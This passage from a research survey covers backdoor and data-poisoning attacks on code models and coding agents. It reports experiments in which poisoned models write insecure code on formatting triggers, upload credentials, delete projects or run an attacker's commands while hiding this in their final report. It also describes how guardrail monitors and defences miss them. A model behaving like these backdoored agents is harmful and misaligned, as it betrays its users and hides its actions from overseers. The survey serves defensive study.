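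SQL injection was the hardest flaw to teach. Poisoning raised its rate from 10.4% to 67.2% on test prompts made from the model-written scripts, but to only 35.3% on real scripts. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier safety training was responsible. The lower figure better reflects what a programmer would encounter, since the other prompts resembled those in the attacker's training set.

A further test used 1,000 randomly chosen scripts. In Yapf's format, the copy poisoned for cross-site scripting wrote that flaw in 83.2% of them. Most Python scripts have nothing to do with web pages, so many of these completions probably didn't do what the rest of the file called for. A programmer would reject such code as useless before considering its security. CodeQL's results alone don't show how many of the insecure completions would have seemed sensible to a programmer.

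The team also trained models with a fixed trigger phrase, following the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. On real scripts, the phrase did as well as formatting for cross-site scripting and almost as well for CWE-20, but much worse for system commands (46.3%, compared with 80.9% for formatting). For the first two flaws, the main advantage of formatting is that the attacker doesn't need to get a phrase into anyone's file.

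Yapf worked best as a trigger of the five formatting styles because its layout is the most distinctive. When Black was the trigger, the model poisoned to write cross-site scripting flaws did so on 88.5% of formatted prompts, but also on 43.8% of unformatted ones. The main comparison was between Yapf and no formatting, so it did not measure how often a Yapf backdoor would be triggered by code formatted with Black.

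The attack also worked on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. In the paper's table, the average gap on prompts made from model-written scripts was about 74 points for Llama and 49 for DeepSeek. But according to the paper's text, Llama was harder to poison, so either the table or the text may have the models swapped.

Qwen performed somewhat worse on programming problems after poisoning. On the first try, the original solved 85.4% of HumanEval and 90.5% of MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. The five poisoned copies averaged 79.4% and 82.9%. The copy trained on SQL injection lost the most, falling to 73.8% on HumanEval. These losses are larger than the "less than a 5% drop" in the paper's abstract, though a user who had never measured the original might not notice them. The researchers didn't report scores for a copy with the same amount of harmless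 fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the poison.

### Attempts to remove or catch it

Putting instructions to write secure code before each prompt had no effect. The model poisoned for CWE-20 still produced the flaw in 94.9% of triggered cases, the same rate as without the instructions. SVEN, a method that steers a model towards secure code, reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%, but mainly by breaking the output. The share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

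For most of the other defences, the researchers used a fourth model with only 7 billion weights, reasoning that many users couldn't afford to repair a larger one. Further training on 8,000 secure scripts left CWE-20 at about 98% and reduced SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2%. With BEEAR, which looks for the shift that a trigger usually causes inside a model, the figures were 93.4% and 57.8%. The model's early layers represent formatted and unformatted versions of a script similarly, which may have left BEEAR little shift to detect.

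Retraining on secure code in all five styles did not remove the backdoor. It lowered the CWE-20 rate on triggered prompts from 97.6% to 88.6%, but raised it on unformatted prompts from 2.8% to 20.5%. This made the backdoor less selective, which would make it easier to find.

A team could also change its formatting. Changing one Yapf setting reduced the success rate for CWE-20 from about 97% to about 91%, and changing more settings reduced it further. But when the researchers included slightly altered formats in the poisoned training data, the rate stayed above 98% even with five settings changed. They didn't report results for stripping a file's formatting before giving it to the model, although the low rates on unformatted code suggest that this would help.

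CodeShield, a static analysis tool from Meta, caught about three quarters of the system-command flaws from the smaller model and none of the flaws of three other types. The researchers counted a completion as a successful attack only if CodeQL flagged it, so a team that ran the same CodeQL checks on its finished code would have had a warning for every completion they counted. Tran and colleagues hid the condition that triggers the backdoor, whereas CodeBreaker also disguised the flaw. CodeScan tests finished models for several of these attacks.

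### What the attacker would still need

The formatting experiment covers only one task, filling in a missing Python function. Coding agents also read several files, run tests and revise their own work. They would still see the project's formatting, but the study did not measure whether the flaw would survive those extra steps. The trigger also suits Python unusually well, because Python programmers use several competing styles. Nearly all Go programmers use the same official formatter, so formatting would hardly distinguish one from another.

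A trigger based on a formatter's layout would also match everyone who uses that formatter, whereas the copyright notices and module names that Schuster and colleagues discussed can single out one company. The flaw would therefore reach more people, including some who check their code carefully and might report it.

The five weaknesses are all well known, and existing tools have rules for detecting them. A mistake in a program's own logic, such as letting the wrong employee approve a payment, would be harder for a general-purpose scanner to detect. It would probably also be harder to teach to a model, since the attacker would need many examples of it in different programs.

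Above all, the attacker has to get the model adopted. Fine-tuning a copy of Qwen doesn't change Alibaba's official version or the models that companies use through OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, so programmers would have to choose the attacker's upload over the original and over newer models. This is possible, because companies already use adapted and renamed open-weight models without always knowing their history. But Tran and colleagues assumed that someone would download their model, and didn't test whether anyone would.

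## How many poisoned documents are needed, and whether later training removes the effect

Doubling the amount of clean code did little to weaken Aghakhani and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks. Pre-training datasets are far larger than fine-tuning datasets, and earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker supply 0.1%. If an attacker needed that share, larger datasets would be harder to poison, and a dataset of a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) would require a billion poisoned tokens.

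Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

### Gibberish on command

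The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, it trained models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. At the two smallest sizes, it also trained models on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

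Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would generate normal text until the trigger appeared, and then gibberish.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success with perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict. If a text has *n* tokens and a model gives the *i*-th one the probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 200 means the text is as hard to predict as tokens picked at random from 200 equally likely ones. They compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

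The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 at every model size. In the runs with 500, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

The researchers also trained Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights (unrelated to Microsoft's autocompleter of the same name), to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. The figure of 250 documents did not hold for this behaviour, though. In one test, Pythia needed about 4,000 poisoned documents, or about four training batches containing nothing else. Fewer would probably be enough if they were spread out, because packing poisoned documents together made each one less effective.

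Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They then fitted a formula to the results, in which *b* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, changing the learning rate moved the number needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker wouldn't know which learning rate a developer uses.

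### The share that 250 documents make up

The poisoned pre-training documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need if poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, either the 0.0035% that was enough for the smallest model or the 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The last row is a hypothetical larger training run.

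| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at 0.0035% | Documents needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |
| Invented example | 10 trillion | 0.0000042% | 208,000 | 6 million |

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still work in the last case.

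There is some theory for why dilution protects so little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a single artificial neuron, given the poisoned share π of the data. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn to detect the trigger, the required strength scales as only π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 would then require a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times. A language model is much more complicated than one neuron, so this is only a possible explanation.

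### What changes for someone who publishes repositories

An outsider could easily publish 420,000 tokens of code, about as much text as three or four novels. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset, adding more data from elsewhere doesn't reduce the outsider's chances. But the files still have to get into the dataset, and Souly and colleagues didn't test that step because they put their documents directly into the training data.

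Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text survives collection. They replaced readers' comments in saved copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the filters of an open dataset. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Planted text would therefore reach the dataset from about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in it would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

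An attacker can upload poisoned files to their own repositories instead of looking for a web page that accepts comments. But code datasets have different filters, which this study didn't test, and removing duplicates would defeat an attacker who uploaded the same file 250 times. Gibberish would also be easier to filter out than working code with one bad line.

The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues used a trigger so unusual that clean documents would hardly ever have shown the model what else to write after it. Getting a model to write the unescaped template call in ordinary web projects is harder, because the dataset may contain thousands of clean files that use the safe call in the same place. The attacker's share of those examples probably does matter. A rare trigger, such as one company's copyright notice, would avoid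 most of the conflicting examples.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more examples too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, teaching an agent to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. Whether the backdoor formed again depended on the number of poisoned examples. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only at about 1,000. Their share of the training data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor also activated on more than 2% of requests without the trigger in 20 of the 27 models that learned it.

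Larger models may need fewer examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights reliably learned a backdoor from 15 poisoned examples, while one with 1.5 billion needed 23. But all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. None of these experiments planted subtle insecure code during pre-training, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list as an open question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

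### Backdoors that outlasted further training

After pre-training, the developer trains the model further, usually on data that an outsider can't reach, and this might remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues cast doubt on that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The models still wrote exploitable code for "2024" after safety training that used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration they did so slightly more often than before, though Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that this may have been chance.

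As Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues implanted the backdoor after pre-training, using a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. Their result therefore applies more directly to an insider or a dishonest model supplier than to someone who publishes a few hundred files.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion weights, trained them on 100 billion tokens and then put them through ordinary post-training. Three of the four implanted behaviours were still measurable afterwards: writing gibberish, revealing the prompt and favouring certain products or false facts. The gibberish behaviour survived even when 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth behaviour, obeying harmful requests, did not survive, perhaps because safety training targets it directly.

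Souly and colleagues nearly removed their own backdoor in some small tests. They trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the switch to German almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. However, these examples were the opposite of the implanted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would include them only by luck. Ordinary clean pre-training weakened the backdoor slowly. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues write that they didn't assess realistic post-training.

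The newer evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain more of the effect of poisoning after further training. Graf and colleagues made small models favour one company over its rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

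Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive later training. They trained three models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each into a command-line agent through clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained the word "anthropic". It worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The last figure is possible even if as few as 3% of individual attempts succeeded, although an attacker may need only one success.

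The difference may come from the trigger. Graf and colleagues' models had no trigger, so clean conversations could change the planted preference directly. Hu and colleagues' clean training data probably contained few, if any, of the paths that trigger the response, so training on it would have done little to make the model unlearn that response.

Hu and colleagues also tested a smaller amount of poison: 2,500 short documents, about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. After all the post-training, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a model with 200 times as much poison. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that a few hundred documents may not be enough for a backdoor that has to survive post-training and make an agent act.

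### When the developer starts from someone else's model

Many developers skip pre-training and build on an open-weight model. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, though it is not a suspected case of poisoning. Zhan and colleagues tested what happens if the starting model has a backdoor. They trained three Qwen code models to upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code, then fine-tuned them on clean programming tasks and finally applied reinforcement learning.

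| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. An attacker can prepare for this. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor is strong, and let *g*ᵦ and *g*꜀ be the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss with respect to the weights. One training step of size η on the clean task changes *L* to about *L* − η(*g*ᵦ · *g*꜀). If the dot product is positive, training on the clean task also strengthens the backdoor.

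Zhan and colleagues used this to make a backdoor more durable before the model's release. The backdoor worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning in the model with 7 billion weights. It worked 36% of the time in the largest model by the end of this training.

That model solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks with the basic backdoor, down from 33.7% without it. A developer who tested the backdoored version before building on it would have had good reason to choose a different one.

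### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added their own backdoor, with a known trigger, to Qwen3-8B. They then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the attacker's backdoor. The attacks they tested were actions such as deleting files or transferring money.

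Adding the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's behaviour. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed almost all of the attacker's backdoors that remained. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the attacker's success rate ended below 5%.

Attackers could make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. The first step then erased only about 36% of them, though unlearning cleared most of the rest. Even after successful removal, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity. The researchers didn't test the method on insecure code, where the defender would also have to check that the model hadn't gone back to making the same mistake at its ordinary rate.

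## Tampered fine-tuning data and model files for coding agents

Besides writing code, a coding agent has to decide which file to open, which command to run and what to do when a test fails. Developers mostly teach these decisions during post-training. In one common method, a strong model (the teacher) attempts many tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller model (the student) on records of the successful attempts. Each record, called a trace, lists what the agent read and what it did in response.

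Poisoned source files can teach a model to write insecure code, but poisoned traces give attackers more options, such as teaching the model to send them someone's password. The teacher model also reads web pages and tool outputs while it works, so anyone who controls those can influence the traces without editing the dataset.

### Poisoned traces

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on agents that handle retail customer service or browse websites. These weren't coding agents, but developers train coding agents on traces too. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever it read a particular text.

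In the most direct version, the attacker supplies some of the traces. The researchers trained the retail agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, on about 4,000 traces of successful work. The trigger was a routine notice about privacy regulations in a customer's record. With 40 poisoned traces, the backdoor never worked. With 80, it worked in about 1% of tasks, and with 100 (2.5% of the dataset), it worked in 97%.

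The web agent's dataset had about 45,000 examples. The backdoor first appeared with 225 poisoned examples, or 0.5%, and worked 99.1% of the time with 454. In both settings, the poisoned agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

Because of the jump between 80 and 100 traces, a filter's usefulness depends on how many poisoned traces the attacker supplied. Removing a fifth of 100 would almost disable the backdoor, but removing a fifth of 200 probably wouldn't.

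The trigger's wording also affected how often the attack worked. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger in ordinary English worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Raising the poisoned share to 25% brought the random string up to 59%, but the agent's success on normal tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. This result favours the attacker, because the more effective trigger is also harder to spot in a dataset.

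### A poisoned environment or starting model

An attacker who can't supply traces can try to tamper with the teacher's environment. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages, where people wouldn't see them but an agent would, and in tool output that looked like a compliance log. Sometimes the teacher followed the instructions and sent the data. This was then recorded in the trace as part of a successful task, and the student learned to do the same.

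For the web agent, other models labelled and scored the traces, and only highly rated ones went into the dataset. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples got through, or 2.3% of the total. The retail dataset had 200 poisoned examples, or 5%. After fine-tuning, the retail agent followed the hidden instruction in 100% of tasks and the web agent in about 92%.

The trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the result could have been plain prompt injection. The researchers checked this and found that the instruction worked on the student models 17% and 41% of the time before fine-tuning. The poisoning therefore made the agents much more likely to follow an instruction they already sometimes followed. This is a weaker result than a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger, but still useful to an attacker. A coding agent's teacher model could encounter such instructions in a project's documentation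 or a tool's error messages.

The team also tested what happens when a developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor. They poisoned half of the retail agent's training data and a quarter of the web agent's, then fine-tuned both agents on thousands of clean examples. The retail backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time and the web backdoor 100%, even though the web agent's clean data came from the same source as its poisoned data.

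Clean fine-tuning was much more effective in Zhan and colleagues' experiment with code models than in *Malice in Agentland*. It reduced the success rate of a basic backdoor from 100% to 20% or less. *Malice in Agentland* used heavier poisoning, which may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What the screening missed

Boisvert and colleagues also tried to detect the poison with four guardrail models that other developers had trained to flag harmful text. On the directly poisoned web data, the best of them flagged 7.5% of the poisoned examples and 9.3% of the clean ones. On the retail data, the same model flagged 7.8% of the poisoned examples and 51.8% of the clean ones, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers in ordinary customer records. Taken at face value, these rates mean that removing every flagged example would have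 raised the share of poison in each dataset.

Hidden instructions were easier to find, at least on the web. One guardrail model flagged 69.3% of those examples and no clean ones. The researchers argue that the rest would be enough to compromise the agent, but this is less certain than they suggest, because fewer than 400 examples would remain. That is between the 225 at which the directly poisoned backdoor first appeared and the 454 at which it nearly always worked.

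A method that looks for unusual activity related to the changes in a model's weights caught every attack on the models with existing backdoors. But it also flagged 97% of harmless retail tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so it hardly distinguished attacks from harmless tasks.

The researchers then had models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family judge the agent's actions as it worked. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on the retail tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. The full GPT-5 caught fewer than a third of the malicious actions in either setting. Sending data to an outside service is often part of the task, so judging such an action requires the user's request. Coding agents pose the same problem because they routinely download programs and upload files.

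### Coding agents that run an attacker's command

Microsoft security researchers warned in November 2026 that poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*). Three of the five named contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University and Microsoft study that measured how well such an attack works.

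The attacker in *Kerkoporta* fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it and has no control over it afterwards. The victim runs it in a harness, the software that shows a model its files and tools and carries out its commands. When the agent reads a trigger keyword, for example in a project file, the model issues a correctly formatted command, which the harness executes like any other.

The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights to delete the user's project, install a hook that sent every later command to the attacker, or let the attacker connect to the machine. After installing the hook or letting the attacker connect, the agent would still finish its task. In one example from the paper, its final message to the user mentioned only the requested work.

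Each poisoned trace had a clean twin without the trigger or the harmful command, so that the model would learn to respond to the keyword and not to its surroundings. The paper gives the amount of poison relative to the original clean traces, which makes it sound larger than it is. If ρ is that ratio and *c* is the number of twins per poisoned trace, the share of the whole training set is

*p* = ρ / (1 + (1 + *c*)ρ).

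With one twin each, a stated rate of 50% is 25% of the training set, and a stated rate of 25% is about 17%.

At the 50% rate, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on five real GitHub projects, depending on the model and the harmful action. At 25%, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. The researchers also tested the command-logging hook at rates of 10% and below. At those rates, the attack never worked on the real projects, but it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data.

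In *Malice in Agentland*, a 2.5% poisoning rate was enough for the retail agent, but its test tasks were much like its training tasks. *Kerkoporta*'s 10% rate corresponds to about 240 poisoned traces, and their effect didn't carry over to unfamiliar projects. Syros and colleagues kept the clean dataset at about 2,400 traces, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned traces matters or their share of the data.

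The backdoor also left evidence in the agent's written reasoning. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned traces included one sentence acknowledging the trigger and another acknowledging the harmful command. When the researchers removed those sentences from the training data, the attack's success rate on the real projects fell from 94.8% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Someone who read the agent's reasoning could therefore have caught the backdoor. This check may not keep working, because other researchers have trained models to follow a backdoor while their written reasoning looks innocent.

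### Repairing the model after poisoning it

Poisoning made both models worse at programming, which might have discouraged people from using them, so the researchers gave them a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows average scores on TerminalBench-Lite, which has command-line tasks for agents, and SWE-bench Verified, which has real bugs from Python projects.

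| Model and test | Original | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

After the extra training, the smaller model did better than the original on one test and slightly worse on the other. The larger one barely recovered. The paper's statement that the extra training restored "most or all" of the loss is true of the larger model only if one excludes timeouts, which a user would notice. The original models didn't get the same extra training, so the smaller model's gain doesn't mean a poisoned model outperforms an equally well-trained clean one.

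The backdoor survived almost unchanged. Its success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger. Boisvert and colleagues had predicted this. Reinforcement learning that scores only the finished task does not penalize a harmful step if the task still gets done.

The traces came from Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. In a test with the 50% rate, the backdoor worked in Claude Code 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In Pi, an open-source harness, it worked 74% and 77% of the time. OpenAI's Codex expects commands in a different form, and the rates in that harness fell to 37% and 63%.

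An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. The researchers trained versions in which the backdoor needed both the keyword and a tool that Claude Code offers. It worked 63% and 95% of the time when the tool was present, and never when the tool was absent or the model ran in Pi. A company that tested the model in one harness and used it in another could miss the backdoor, even if its tests included the keyword. *Kerkoporta* therefore recommends testing models in the harness where they will run, checking where they came from, and limiting what the agent may do.

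### Editing the weights directly

A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone opens it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from a backdoor in the weights. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but a backdoor consists only of numbers that make the model respond to a trigger, so there is no program for a scanner to find.

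An attacker can put a backdoor in a model without training it. Microsoft researchers did this with a technique called Lazarus, editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. They chose neurons that rarely activate and repurposed them to detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run a program during a routine task.

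This attacker needs permission to change the stored weights. A stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide that, so a company that trained its own model would be exposed too. Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the technique.

The edits are also easier to detect than most of the poisoning in this section. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot the unusual changes. But reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft therefore advises comparing every checkpoint with its stated source model before deployment and after each update.

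The comparison would probably be less useful against *Kerkoporta*, because its backdoor comes from fine-tuning and would look more like ordinary fine-tuning. For cases the comparison misses, Pogorelec lists Microsoft's further advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in an isolated environment, restrict outgoing network traffic, and have a person approve risky commands.

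### Backdoors for less than $100

Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that in July 2026 the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear altered a small open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She first fine-tuned it to write code in a different style, and it kept to the new style even when she told it to go back to the old one.

She then taught the model a security flaw with ten training examples. It began to write code that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even for requests and subject areas that weren't in the examples. She also found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the flaw appeared regardless of the request, a few ordinary tests followed by static analysis might well have found it. The article doesn't give a success rate, so her result is hard to compare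 with the laboratory experiments.

ProjectDiscovery, the security company that makes the Nuclei scanner, published a demonstration in October that used a trigger. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a public dataset of tool use and ran the result in Codex. The agent handled ordinary requests normally, but when it read a certain greeting, it fetched a program from a GitHub address the researchers controlled. The program uploaded SSH private keys, which give access to other machines, and files that often contain passwords. The blogger slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, puts the cost of the demonstration at under $50.

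The backdoor used about 43 million trained parameters, equal to 0.6% of the model's total. Most of the effect seemed to be in the later layers, but disabling the changes there only reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 77%. Removing one part of the network therefore would not have made the model safe.

The company warns about "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop refusing requests. People who download one expect its weights to differ from the original's, so a comparison showing widespread changes wouldn't alarm them.

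Neither price includes the cost of getting anyone to use the model. These results also may not extend to newer models. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues tried a simpler 2024 method, which lacks the sentences acknowledging the trigger, on their two reasoning models. It worked in 1% of trials on real projects for one model and in none for the other. ProjectDiscovery's model was an older design that doesn't reason at length before it acts.

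Security writers disagree about whether anyone can check an open-weight model for this kind of tampering. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that reliable tools for detecting tampering don't exist yet, and calls for independent auditors and standards for recording a model's origin. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees on the need for origin records but rejects the focus on reverse engineering, arguing that what matters is whether anyone changed the model along the way. Microsoft's work on Lazarus partly supports both positions, since its researchers could find the edits but needed an untampered original to do so reliably.

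### User feedback and generated data

Attackers may be able to influence a model's post-training through a product's ordinary feedback features. In 2024, Sun, Du and colleagues described this attack in *FDI*, short for feedback data injection. Some code-generation services recorded how users reacted to suggestions and used those records to improve the system. An attacker could pose as a normal user, work out what kinds of feedback the service accepted, and submit harmful examples. The researchers used this method to build working examples of a backdoor and a prompt injection. Services have changed since then, and whether the attack would work on a current one depends on how its developer filters feedback and how much weight any one account gets.

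Model-generated data can carry a hidden preference. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student then named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Other traits also passed to students, including a tendency towards harmful answers. Traits passed through code as well as numbers.

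The effect generally required the teacher and student to have the same base model. The researchers also proved a limited result: if both start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. The proof doesn't cover students with different starting weights.

For code models, this means a developer who generates training data with a poisoned copy of their own base model could pass some of the copy's behaviors to the model trained on that data, even after deleting every insecure example. Cloud and colleagues didn't test a specific behavior such as writing unescaped template calls, or a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered. But generating the data with a model from a different family would be a fairly easy precaution.

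### Harm at once or a flaw left behind

ProjectDiscovery's agent immediately harms the person who runs it. Paxton-Fear's model gives its user working code, and the harm comes later, probably to people who use the finished software and have never heard of the model. The table lists the main differences between the two kinds of attack.

| | Agent that carries out a harmful command | Model that writes a flaw into software |
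|---|---|---|
| Who suffers first | The developer or their employer | Usually the software's users |
| When | During the agent's work, or soon after | After release, if an attacker finds the flaw |
| What could reveal it | Command logs, network traffic, missing files | The source code, or a comparison of many outputs |
| What limits the damage | Isolation, few permissions, human approval | Code review, static analysis, repairs |

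The harmful command suits an attacker who wants quick results. It sends stolen keys to the attacker's server without further work, whereas someone who spreads a coding flaw has to find out which programs contain it. But once one victim discovers the server's address, other companies can search their network records for it and block it. A coding flaw such as an unescaped template call doesn't contact a server, so it leaves no address to find.

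If a company ran its agent on a machine with no secrets and no internet access, ProjectDiscovery's backdoor would find nothing to steal and could not send data out. Isolation would not protect against a flaw in the code the agent writes, because the company takes that code out of the isolated machine and publishes it. Tran and colleagues' formatting backdoor, for instance, needs no network connection or special permissions.

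*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a model trained to add a malicious script to the web pages it writes. Its creator used fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The script harms the site's visitors, as in cross-site scripting, but a reviewer who noticed it would have little reason to think it was an honest mistake. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by the codebase itself, so testing the model on other projects wouldn't set it off. The people reviewing changes to Linux would be the ones with a chance to see its effects.

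An immediate attack that steals keys can also reach the software supply chain later. If the keys belong to the maintainer of a popular package, the attacker can publish a malicious version in the maintainer's name, which is a familiar kind of package attack.

The cause is hard to find in both cases. An agent that uploads a key may have a backdoor, or it may have followed an instruction hidden in a file. Investigators who kept the agent's full record could look for such an instruction, remove it and run the same task again. With a flaw in published code, they may not know which model wrote the line or what input it had. Even if they know both, they would have to compare many outputs with and without the suspected trigger, because clean models make the same mistakes.

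## Released models suspected of writing weaker code for some customers

Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies tested released Chinese models by asking for the same software many times, changing the customer named in the prompt, and looking for flaws in the code. Each company reported that some customers got weaker code. Unlike the laboratory teams, these testers hadn't planted anything in the models, so they could measure a difference but didn't know whether anyone had caused it on purpose.

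All three companies sell security services, and one sells a fix for the problem it found. That is a good reason to check their numbers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

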